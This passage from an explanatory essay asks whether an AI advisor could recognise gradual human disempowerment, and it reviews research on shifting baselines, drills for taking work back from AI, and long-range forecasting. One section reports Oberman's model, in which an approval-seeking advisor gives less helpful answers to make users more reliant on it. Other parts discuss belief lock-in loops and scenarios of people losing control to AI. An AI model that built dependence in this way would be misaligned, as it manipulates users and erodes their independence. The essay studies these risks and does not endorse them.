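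The evidence for the yearly losses is weak. Some of it concerns organisations that outsourced work, such as the British prison service, for which Sahoo cites a loss of about 8 percent a year. But Sahoo also supports a yearly rate by citing losses of about the same size per month, 10 to 15 percent, in people's ability to correct AI. A loss of 10 percent a month compounds to 72 percent a year. As evidence of a monthly loss of complex skills, Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, although that article is about short-term memory.

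Sahoo checks the model against American federal spending on prevention, which fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. The decline of about 2.8 percent a year is a sixth of the combined rate in the model. Most of it also came before governments could delegate much to AI, so it can't test whether delegation erodes capacity. The model describes a feedback that an advisor should look for, but its dates follow almost entirely from the chosen numbers.

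### Resistance and sudden breaks

Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios, mainly those of Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including feedback that worsens disempowerment but leaving out conflict and organised resistance. As a result, they have no mechanism for a decisive break. The same criticism applies to Sahoo's model. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and thinks the highly skilled professionals threatened by AI may be better at organising. The path of disempowerment could then branch, reverse or end abruptly. Jedlička calls the abrupt case a "social singularity", a break in society that could happen before very advanced AI exists, because people expect it to arrive.

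The possibility of resistance is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which human influence declines smoothly to zero, but a weaker reason to expect that influence to recover. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and resistance generally works best while institutions still need the people who resist. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to be able to contain a revolt. Resistance also makes an advisor's deadline for warning more uncertain, because it could restore people's influence or provoke a crackdown that ends it within weeks.

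Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. If so, a country that had lost skills might relearn them from one that had kept them, and the world's deadline would come later than any one country's.

### Changing course while it is still cheap

A ratchet is a particular problem for an advisor that waits for data. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. In the benefits example, the monthly data took 8.9 years to show a decline of half a point a year. By then, taking claims back would cost $51 million, so the warning would come just too late for a legislature willing to pay up to $50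 million.

An advisor that can't forecast the effects could still test, before any harm appears, whether people can go back. Moon and Boudreaux recommend such tests and note that organisations would have to maintain the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation. The simplest test is to have people take a function back for a week and record the errors, the backlog and how long they need to return to a normal pace.

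Research on tipping points supports this approach. Scheffer and colleagues suggest measuring recovery from small, deliberate disturbances, which needn't be large enough to tip the system, and report that local tests may be enough to reveal a threshold for a much larger system. A test can also reveal a ratchet that doesn't show up in ordinary data. Suppose a benefits office needs four days to reach its normal pace in the first year's drill, six in the second and nine in the third. It passes every time, but recovery takes 50% longer each year, and an advisor can warn about that while going back is still easy. The drills also keep the staff in practice.

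An office might pass a test of taking back its work from AI systems, but that wouldn't show that a whole government could do the same. A hundred offices might each pass by calling in the same 200 retired officials, who couldn't help them all at once. During each test, AI systems elsewhere would also still be running the payroll, the phones and the courts.

Bargaining power is even harder to test, because a drill can show that the staff are able to run the office without AI, but not that they would be allowed to do so permanently. Someone with authority orders the drill, and the company that supplies the AI system has no reason to object because everyone knows the system will soon be back. Taking the function back for good would cut that company's income and might leave the country behind rivals that kept using AI.

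## Would an advisor's sense of what is normal shift along with society's?

The drills at the benefits office reveal a problem only if someone remembers that recovery took four days in the first year. An official who joined in the third year might think nine days was normal.

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described this mistake in his own field and called it shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that fisheries scientists judge losses against the stocks they saw at the start of their careers. Each new generation starts with smaller stocks and takes them as normal, so each sees only part of the decline. Pauly thought old anecdotes could help. In the 1920s, for example, a colleague's grandfather was annoyed by bluefin tuna tangling themselves in his mackerel nets between Denmark and Sweden. Tuna must have been common there to be a nuisance.

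Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) describes how Sarah Papworth and colleagues tested the idea in Cherry Burton, a village in Yorkshire. They asked 50 residents to name the village's three most common birds in 2006 and twenty years earlier. Young and old did equally well on 2006, but older people did better on the past. The residents also said whether four species had become more or less common, and for three of them accuracy rose with age. Papworth and colleagues call this generational amnesia, because older people hadn't passed on what they knew.

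They also looked for personal amnesia, in which people live through a change and forget it. Residents who thought nothing had changed tended to name today's common birds when asked about the past. This evidence is weaker, because someone who never knew which birds used to be common might also guess today's. The correct lists for the two dates also differed by only one bird, with the blackbird replacing the feral pigeon, so residents had little change to remember.

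Eleven years later, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, found more evidence of the syndrome but noted that there was still little overall. A later review, *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reports effects that vary widely in size. In one Italian study, the youngest generation of fishers perceived over 80 percent fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did, while some studies elsewhere found almost no difference between generations.

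### Retraining as a change of generation

Developers replace AI models, often within months, with ones trained on newer text. A model's default picture of how people do something depends heavily on how its training text describes that activity. Today's models will probably describe an asylum decision as the work of an official. If most text in 2040 describes an AI system deciding and an official signing, a model trained then may treat that arrangement as normal.

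Suppose the amount of text published each year grows by 15 percent. About half of everything ever published is then less than five years old, and the average page is about seven years old. If a model took the average of its training text as normal, its baseline would always be about seven years behind the present. If an indicator of human influence fell by half a point a year, it would seem to be down by about 3.5 points against that baseline after twenty years, and still by about 3.5 points after forty, when the actual decline was 20 points. A scientist who had worked throughout those forty years would remember the level at which the decline began.

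The text is changing quickly. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in one in ten webpages in July 2026, and in more than a third of pages published since the release of ChatGPT. But the growth may be slowing. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the firm Graphite found that AI's share of new online articles reached 48 percent within two years of ChatGPT's release and has stayed around half since early 2025.

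These figures don't show that models' norms have moved. An AI-written article can describe a world that people run, and AI writing might even help older norms persist, because AI systems learned from older text. A model can also distinguish a page written in 2025 from one written in 2045, so it doesn't have to average them. The seven-year lag describes what a model might assume if nobody asked it to look further back.

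An advisor that does look further back has a great advantage over Pauly's scientists. It could read every surviving set of council minutes since 1950 and count how often councillors rejected a draft. Developers can also keep old models unchanged, which is impossible with scientists. If a 2026 model and a 2046 model judged the same arrangement with the same briefing, any difference between their judgments would suggest how far the sense of what is normal had shifted.

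### Can a model see the past as people saw it then?

Counting rejected drafts is fairly easy, but it's harder to know what people at the time expected and whether they would have thought a given arrangement left them in charge.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent past viewpoints, using 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Some questions test facts or inferences, while the hardest require a model to write what a particular kind of person might have written. One is about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have answered in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education before Macaulay took it up. One of the wrong answers comes from a British colonial commission of 1882, which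 credited Macaulay.

Another AI model compared each answer with authentic passages and with wrong answers. Underwood and colleagues set the scale so that an authentic passage would score 90 on average in the writing tasks:

| Model | Knowledge and inference | Writing from a past viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 71.4 |
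| Talkie, trained only on text from before 1931 | 22.6 | 32.9 |

The best models know the period well but still caricature it. They exaggerate whatever differs most from today, so characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become excessively pious. An advisor that did the same might portray everyone in 2020 as fiercely attached to human judgment, and so overstate how much people had lost by their own standards. But models are quickly getting better at writing from a past viewpoint, and they can often recognise their own failures. When the reasoning models chose between one of their poor answers and an authentic passage, they picked the authentic one 71 to 84 percent of the time. An advisor with a good archive would have authentic passages to compare with its own writing.

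*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a seemingly simpler method, which is to tell a modern model to forget everything after a certain date. This worked about 82.5 percent of the time when a question asked directly about a later fact, but only about 19.2 percent of the time when the later fact mattered indirectly. For example, a model told that it is 2018 should answer that the next Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 hasn't happened yet.

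Two reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions, succeeding between 48 and 72 percent of the time. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, raised three models' success on them to between 59 and 70 percent by having each model first restate its cutoff date and then recall what people knew by then. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. But such failures would affect the comparison an advisor needs. When it judges how people in 2020 would have seen AI-drafted court judgments, its knowledge that such judgments later became routine could make them seem less startling than they would have been. Models trained only on old text avoid this problem, but they are much less capable, as Talkie's scores show.

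Archives also have gaps. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* compared written records of extreme weather over several centuries with natural records and found signs of shifting baselines in the written ones. Its explanation draws on the tendency, well known to historians, to record what is unusual and leave out what is normal. Ordinary human involvement is easily left out for this reason. A newspaper will report the first court to use an AI judge, but few people in 2015 recorded that a human clerk had read their letter. Surveys begun now of which tasks are done by people and which by AI would be more useful to an advisor in 2045 than any attempt to reconstruct the 2020s from memory.

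Memory can also make the past look better than it was, and an advisor that relied on it could raise a false alarm. People commonly believe that morals have declined, although surveys over the decades show little change. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Britain and the United States chatted with either Talkie, a model trained on old texts, or GPT-5.5, and predicted its moral judgments. Before the chat, those assigned to Talkie rated people's concern for being kind and honest 0.80 points lower today than a century ago, on a seven-point scale. After the chat, that gap was gone, while the gap among people who talked to GPT-5.5 barely changed. The experiment shows how easily a conversation with an AI system can change someone's sense of what used to be normal, though Talkie can't establish how kind people were in 1930.

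### When people come to want less control

An advisor with perfect records could still find no loss if people's wishes had changed. Suppose 80 percent of citizens in 2030 want elected officials to set the school curriculum, and officials do. By 2060 an AI system sets it, and 80 percent of citizens prefer that. If the advisor measures how many people have the arrangement they want, it gets 80 percent in both years. If it judges the 2060 arrangement by the wishes of 2030, it gets at most 20 percent. Both calculations use correct facts, so the records can't settle which one the advisor should use.

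In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit disputed Davidson's view that people who keep their economic power will also keep their influence over culture, because they are its consumers. Kulveit argued that consumers' preferences, which economists usually take as given, come largely from culture, so anyone who dominates the production of culture also shapes what consumers want. As an example, he cited anonymous Twitter accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who have almost no economic power but, in his view, influence right-wing American debate and even what Elon Musk thinks.

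Davidson replied that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, and so will still control what shapes their preferences. That depends on how the owners use these systems. For example, the owner of a video service that promotes whatever people watch longest has legal control of it but may have no opinion about how it changes what viewers want.

A change of preference can also be good, so an advisor that treated every such change as damage would sometimes be wrong. Another commenter pointed out that kings and aristocrats gave up power partly because they read commoners such as Voltaire and were sincerely convinced. The commenter thinks Voltaire succeeded partly because he was right, and has some hope that AI writers competing freely would persuade humanity to give up power only if that were the right choice.

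An advisor could judge whether a change is legitimate by looking at how it came about. Two towns might both vote to let AI run their schools' timetables. In one, residents have tried both arrangements for a year and prefer the AI system. In the other, nobody on the staff can draw up a timetable any more, and residents get most of their news from a service owned by the AI system's supplier. Even if the votes were identical, the second would be much weaker evidence that people had freely chosen to give up control.

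The advisor may not need to settle how much persuasion is too much. It could report that an arrangement is a large loss by the standards of 2030 but no loss by those of 2060, and explain how people's views changed in between. People could then decide whether they endorse the change. The danger is that an advisor that follows only its principals' present wishes would leave out the older standard, because nobody it serves still holds it.

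### The advisor's own influence

An advisor can also cause the loss it is supposed to recognise. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later can't find the way alone, even though the driver's goals haven't changed.

In Oberman's model, a person follows the advice with probability ε in each round and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes as follows:

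ε(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)ε(*t*) + η(1 − ε(*t*))

Here η is how much the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The person's power is what they can guarantee for themselves whatever the advisor says:

*W* = max over the person's plans of (min over the advisor's messages of *V*)

*V* is how well things turn out by the person's own standard, and Oberman considers *W* for every standard the person might have. The advisor's power is how far it could move events from the course they would have taken without it.

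Oberman proves that *W* never rises as ε rises, whatever the person wants. The proof assumes that the advisor can recommend anything the person could have done alone. A more influential advisor can then always imitate a less influential one by sometimes recommending what the person was about to do anyway, so its worst possible advice is at least as harmful as the other's.

This also applies to a kind advisor. Suppose a person gets 1 for doing a hard task they value and 0 for an easy one, and follows advice 40 percent of the time. They can guarantee themselves only 0.6 a round, because the advisor could recommend the easy task. If it always recommends the hard one, they get 1 a round. An advisor that measured results would report no loss, while one that measured guarantees would report a loss of 40 percent. Oberman takes the second view from the republican tradition in political philosophy,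 which holds that a slave with a kind master is still not free, though others may feel that relying on a good doctor is nothing like slavery.

Oberman's main theorem concerns an advisor that developers reward for users' approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person more reliant. People who rely on the advisor also rate it more highly. The reliance-building answer pays if each future round counts for more than a fraction γ* of the one before:

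γ* = *c* / (αη + *c*(1 − δ))

Here *c* is the approval lost immediately and α is the approval that reliance adds. In Oberman's example, *c* is 0.1, α is 1, η is 0.01 and reliance never fades, so γ* is about 0.91. The first reliance-building answer loses 0.1 in approval immediately and adds 0.01 in every later round. If each round counts for 95 percent as much as the one before, the added approval is worth 0.097 over 14 later rounds and 0.102 over 15. So the best strategy never builds reliance if the advisor's memory resets every 15 rounds, but does if it resets every 16.

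Without resets, the advisor stops building reliance after 64 rounds, when the person follows its advice about 47 percent of the time. If each round counts for 99 percent of the one before, it continues for 229 rounds and the figure reaches 90 percent. A safety check at launch wouldn't catch this, because every message passes if none can change behaviour by more than the current ε. Oberman shows that a fixed cap on ε limits how much of the guarantee people can lose, and frequent resets remove the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure reverses the effects of advice that people have already followed.

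The theorem doesn't apply directly to an honest advisor that isn't seeking approval, but such an advisor could still reduce people's guarantees without any incentive to do so. The model assumes that the most helpful answers build no reliance, yet the driver came to rely on the directions because they were good. The model also doesn't account for how advice can increase a person's power by helping them make a better plan of their own, for instance when a suggested detour lets them guess that there is traffic ahead. Oberman leaves changes in what the person wants to future work.

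An advisor could measure its own influence if people sometimes wrote down their decision before seeing its advice. Suppose a manager's final decisions match the advice in 90 cases out of 100. If 85 of the manager's initial decisions already matched, the advice changed few decisions. If only 40 did, the advice changed at least 50.

### Beliefs that come back as evidence

An advisor that learns from its users may also mistake their beliefs for independent evidence. Suppose people wrongly believe they still have plenty of influence. The advisor learns this belief from them and repeats it, they take its answer as confirmation, and the advisor then finds them more confident than before.

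Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this loop with one AI system and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Everyone keeps receiving fresh, noisy measurements. The AI system gives people's reports a weight of λ₁, and people give its reports a weight of λ₂, where 1 means taking a report at full strength. Nobody allows for the fact that the AI system's report already contains their own earlier belief. If

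(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the group becomes confident of a false answer and never recovers, because the repeated beliefs grow faster than the new evidence. At or below that threshold, it finds the truth. With 100 people, a weight of just over a tenth in each direction is enough for the false answer to win. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, so the threshold isn't automatically passed in a large society. A capable advisor that knew about the loop could also subtract its own echo, provided it knew which of its users' beliefs had come from it.

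The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. In simulations, 100 AI agents playing people repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had summarised their opinions. The agents converged on extreme views on all four topics tested, though real people may not behave like that. Qiu and colleagues also measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas were in a year of messages from more than 167,000 chatbot users. Variety turned downward at all three GPT version changes with data to compare, but over the whole year it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. In a separate analysis of the most active users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

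Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version of a chatbot can change what people use it for, even if that version has learned nothing from their opinions. Less varied beliefs also aren't necessarily false.

If everyone in a survey uses the same AI system, an advisor can't tell from the results which views are people's own and which came from the system. Researchers could compare them with people who don't use AI advisors, but they would have to recruit that second group while enough of them remain and before they get most of their opinions from friends who use AI advisors.

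## How far ahead can people or AI systems forecast social change?

An advisor with perfect records and a fixed sense of what is normal would know how much influence people had lost so far, but it would still have to forecast what comes next. If people need eight years to rebuild an institution, as in the earlier example, the warning has to come at least eight years before the point of no return. Researchers have rarely tested forecasts that far ahead, and almost all the forecasters they tested were human.

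### The human record

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' political forecasts, asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to forecast events 5, 10 and 25 years away. He could not score the last forecasts until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Participants estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects with known causes to give forecasters a fair chance.

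The Brier score of a forecast is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In the table, "base rate" is the score of someone who knew beforehand how many changes would happen but not where, and so gave every case the same probability.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
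|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In forecasts 25 years ahead, the nuclear specialists had about half the error of predictions based on the base rate. The border specialists did no better than other educated people and only slightly better than the base rate.

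The difference is larger if any probability above 50 percent counts as a warning. Over all three horizons, nuclear specialists warned in 68 percent of their forecasts about countries that did go nuclear, and 23 percent of their warnings were false. About the same share of border specialists' warnings were false (24 percent), but they warned in only 35 percent of the cases where a border changed.

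Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear forecasts were easier than border forecasts because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand why borders move. Gradual disempowerment looks more like the border questions, since nobody has an engineering theory of how a population loses influence. Tetlock and colleagues extend the trend in forecasting errors to project that border forecasts would become no better than 50-50 guessing just after 50 years, though that curve is based on three forecast horizons.

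It's hard to say whether the study overstates forecasters' ability. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with no step between 0 and 10 percent, so more careful forecasts might have been more accurate. But the researchers had picked manageable questions, and they call the period placid.

Forecasts of ordinary social trends have been less accurate, even over much shorter periods. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports two tournaments in which teams of social scientists received several years of monthly American data on twelve subjects, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. In the first, 86 teams forecast the twelve months from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams used newer data to forecast the last six of those months.

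Grossmann and colleagues compared the teams with three simple methods: the historical average, a random walk from the latest value, and a straight line through past data. In the first tournament, the scientists beat all three methods on one of twelve subjects and were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public. In the second, they beat all three on five subjects, but their errors on polarization were about twice those of the straight line. Teams that had published on a subject did somewhat better at it, but a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

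The first year of a pandemic is unusually hard to forecast, but a society that hands its work to AI will also face conditions that its past data don't cover. In the first tournament, errors were larger for the first six months than for the last six, because many trends jumped when the pandemic began and later drifted back. Unfamiliar conditions therefore reduced accuracy more than forecasting further ahead did. New data helped teams that entered both tournaments, whose later forecasts for the same six months had about 22 percent less error.

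In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams of researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They also had the actual outcomes for half the families to learn from, which made the task easier than a true forecast. An AI advisor would have far more data than these teams, but more data may not help much.

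Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for someone who always guesses the average and 1 for perfect accuracy. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than it is when guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

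The teams used a variety of methods, yet their predictions were all closer to one another than the best prediction was to the truth. A government that gets the same answer from five AI advisors should therefore be careful about taking their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

These were predictions about single families, and totals are often easier to predict. An insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones. It's also unclear why the teams failed. Princeton Insights' *How predictable are life trajectories?* (2020) reports that Salganik's group was still investigating whether the data lacked important variables or whether lives are just hard to predict. A better advisor could help only if the problem was missing variables.

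### Forecasts of AI itself

To forecast how AI will affect human influence, an advisor also has to forecast AI itself, and a good record on other subjects may not carry over. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The blogger sympathises with AI safety advocates and counts many of them among those experts, so the claim warrants some caution.

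An advisor that underestimates how fast AI will spread could warn far too late. For example, people might need eight years to respond, and the advisor might expect them to reach the point of no return in twelve. If AI spreads twice as fast as the advisor assumed, they have only six years.

### Where AI forecasters stand

An AI forecaster is usually a leading general-purpose model inside a program that guides it through research. Astral Codex Ten describes asking one such system whether a new project would halve the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, the system gave a 7 percent chance and cited 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. The similarity of these forecasts is good evidence that the systems can imitate a superforecaster. But nobody will know before 2040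 whether the cold rate halves, and a single outcome can't show which of the three was best.

Metaculus measures forecasters' skill by comparing them on the same questions and placing them on a common scale, because the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right depends on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten estimated from earlier results that the best AI systems had reached about 31 on this scale in July 2026, compared with 36 for the top professionals. AI systems were gaining about 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would catch up around the beginning of 2027. In the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions, two people finished just ahead of an AI system. Another AI entry beat every human in a tournament about financial markets. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the best systems may already have caught up.

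The human record is a fair guide to what AI advisors will manage if AI systems level off near the best people, but a poor one if they keep improving. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (one of Salganik's coauthors) predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think skilled people are already close to the limit set by "irreducible error", the part of the outcome that is effectively random. Astral Codex Ten expects it to be clear by mid-2028 whether AI systems will level off near that point.

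Either result would mostly concern short forecasts. Typical questions are about who will win the next election in Nepal or whether the United States will attack Iran, and they have answers within weeks or months. Astral Codex Ten notes that there is less evidence about long-term questions involving a whole society. Two AI systems put the chance of an American-Chinese treaty to slow AI at 1 and 2.2 percent. The blogger, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the systems' competence. That may be wishful thinking, as the blogger partly admits, but nobody has a track record on such questions that could refute it.

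### From months to decades

Suppose two advisors often give events a 10 percent chance, and those events happen 10 percent of the time for one advisor and 20 percent for the other. By the standard used earlier for trends, telling the two apart takes about 120 independent forecasts. A busy forecasting platform can supply that many in about a year. But 25-year forecasts made today can't be checked until 2051, and their outcomes will hardly be independent, because one war or invention could affect most of them.

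A long forecasting record can also depend on a single event. In 1997, the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study rated nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did. No war came in the next 25 years, so the specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.01 on that question and the others averaged 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out within the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. With only one outcome to judge by, we can't tell whether the specialists were wise or lucky.

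AI systems have a further problem with long-range forecasts. Developers can train them on thousands of recent questions whose answers are now known, but very few 25-year forecasts have been scored. Metaculus had a similar difficulty rewarding human forecasters in 2022, when it asked them to forecast 30 measures of world progress, such as the number of people living in liberal democracies, up to 100 years ahead. It offered $8,000 in prizes for accuracy one year ahead and another $8,000 for three years ahead, but for 2032, 2052 and 2122 it offered $4,000 for good comments instead.

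Old forecasts were often worded too vaguely to score, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if the statistic it refers to is no longer reliable when the forecast comes due. For example, if an advisor predicts what share of asylum decisions officials will make in 2050, the prediction can be checked only if some agency is still counting those decisions.

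Short-range forecasting skill may carry over to longer ranges. In Tetlock's data, accuracy declined more slowly with time on nuclear proliferation, where specialists already had an advantage at short range. But those specialists could draw on earlier cases of countries that built a bomb or gave up trying. No society has ever replaced most human participation with AI, so a forecaster has no base rate and has to decide which older changes are similar enough to count.

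### Tests on a future that has already happened

Researchers can test long-range forecasting without waiting decades by training a model only on old text and having it predict later events. An ordinary model won't work for this test because its training data includes accounts of the events it is supposed to predict.

Talkie, the model with the old-fashioned outlook in the previous section's experiments, is one attempt. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (numbers set during training), trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931.

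Levine and colleagues gave the model nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how much each surprised it. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text given what came before. If *P* is the probability it gives to a whole description, the surprise is

−log₂(*P*) / (length of the description in bytes)

A byte is roughly one letter. A score of 1 means that the model gave each letter, on average, a probability of one half, and less likely text scores higher. Scores rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and stayed about level for later events.

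The test measures how much a description of an event surprises the model, so it doesn't establish that the model could forecast about twenty years ahead. A sentence about the transistor will surprise a model whose training data never included the word, even if the model would have predicted that engineers would somehow replace the radio valve. A description of an unremarkable event may also score well whether or not anyone could have predicted the event. The plateau could mean that the 2000s were no harder to predict than the 1960s, or that the model could already predict nothing about the 1960s.

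The late rise may also come from newer text that accidentally got into the training data. That text gave the model a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, which could make the 1940s look more predictable than they were.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from before the First World War. They measured the surprise of several historical models and a modern one at 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models' surprise rose around their cutoff dates and stayed high, while the modern model's stayed about the same throughout, so the rise isn't merely due to later events being harder to describe. But the modern model's training data covers both the new words and the events, so the comparison can't separate a lack of vocabulary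 from a lack of foresight.

Luo and colleagues also found that these models could correctly date and explain surprisingly few well-known events from before their cutoffs: 34.5 percent for talkie and at most 6.2 percent for the 1913 model. If the models fail to anticipate the 1950s, it could be because they are weak.

Levine and colleagues plan to train larger models and measure how forecasts improve with model size and worsen with time past the cutoff. This could show whether more capable models can forecast further ahead, provided that they compare how well each model predicts text from before and after the cutoff, since larger models usually predict any text better. A more direct test would be to ask the models for probabilities. A researcher could ask the 1913 model how likely British women were to get a parliamentary vote within ten years (some did in 1918), and include many questions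 about changes that never came.

### What more intelligence could fix

Some forecasting errors come from ignorance or poor reasoning. Most of Tetlock's participants who estimated a risk of at least 10 percent over five years did not raise their estimates enough for longer periods. A 20 percent risk in each five-year period amounts to a 67 percent risk over 25 years (1 − 0.8⁵), and any competent AI system can do that calculation. It can also read more than any specialist and reconsider its forecast every day.

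Chaos is harder to overcome. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow large, which is why meteorologists can't forecast the weather on a particular day months ahead. If errors double every year, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten years, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Nobody knows how fast errors grow in forecasts of human influence. They may not grow much where something pulls a society back towards its earlier state. Averages may also be easier to forecast than particular events, just as climate scientists can forecast average conditions much further ahead than daily weather.

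People are harder to forecast when they gain from being unpredictable. Suppose a company wants to hide how much it has automated, and a regulator can inspect only one of its two offices. If the company's advisor is as good as the regulator's, the company's best plan may be to toss a coin to decide which office to hide the automation in. The regulator then has only a 50 percent chance of finding it, however intelligent its advisor is. Most choices aren't like this. If competition does force firms to automate, an advisor can predict that they will without knowing what any manager is thinking.

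A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people will lose control of some institution if nobody warns them, and that every 10 points of announced risk lead them to take precautions that lower the real risk by 5. If the advisor publicly announces 80 percent, the real risk falls to 40. To be accurate, the announced figure *p* has to satisfy

*p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*

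which gives about 53 percent. Sometimes no accurate figure exists. If people act only on a warning above 50 percent, and acting cuts the risk from 80 percent to 10, then an announcement of 80 makes the risk 10, and an announcement of 10 leaves it at 80.

The advisor can avoid this problem by giving two forecasts, one for what happens if people act and one for what happens if they don't, but only one can ever be checked. If people act and keep control, the warning looks like a false alarm to anyone who scores it. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI has an advantage here, because people can ask an AI system for the causal forecast they want even though no one can grade it afterwards. But they would then be trusting the system on a kind of question where it has no track record.

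Forecasts can bring about a loss of human influence as well as prevent one. If a firm's advisor predicts that rivals will automate, the firm has a reason to automate first. The rivals' advisors can then truthfully report that the firm is automating, which gives the rivals a reason to automate too.

### Knowing the direction without the date

Many of these difficulties leave an advisor in deep uncertainty, where the right model, the probabilities or even the possible outcomes are unknown or disputed. One example is the dispute over whether the economy, culture and the state spread losses to one another or keep one another healthy. Suppose a model based on Kulveit's view gives a 90 percent chance of a lasting loss, and one based on Davidson's gives 5 percent. An advisor that gives Kulveit's model a weight of one-fifth gets 22 percent, and one that gives it four-fifths gets 73 percent. These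 figures look precise but mainly reflect the choice of weights. The advisor would do better to report both models' estimates and explain what evidence would favour either model.

A warning may be useful even without a date. Tetlock and colleagues compare long-range forecasters to structural engineers, who can explain how the risk of a house sliding down a hill depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations, but can't predict when it will slide.

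Duvenaud's own forecast describes a sequence of events but gives few dates before 2100. He told Wiblin that he puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by then at 70 to 80 percent. He expects prices to fall and services to improve, perhaps for a long time, while politicians promise to keep humans in charge and fail. The frightening stage, in his view, comes when the machine economy has grown so much that people must compete with machines for a scarce basic resource, such as land or power. If that takes a thousandfold expansion, the economy would have to double about ten times, which could take ten years or fifty. Someone could therefore believe the sequence without knowing how fast it will happen. They could also check the early stages, although falling prices would be weak evidence because optimists expect them too.

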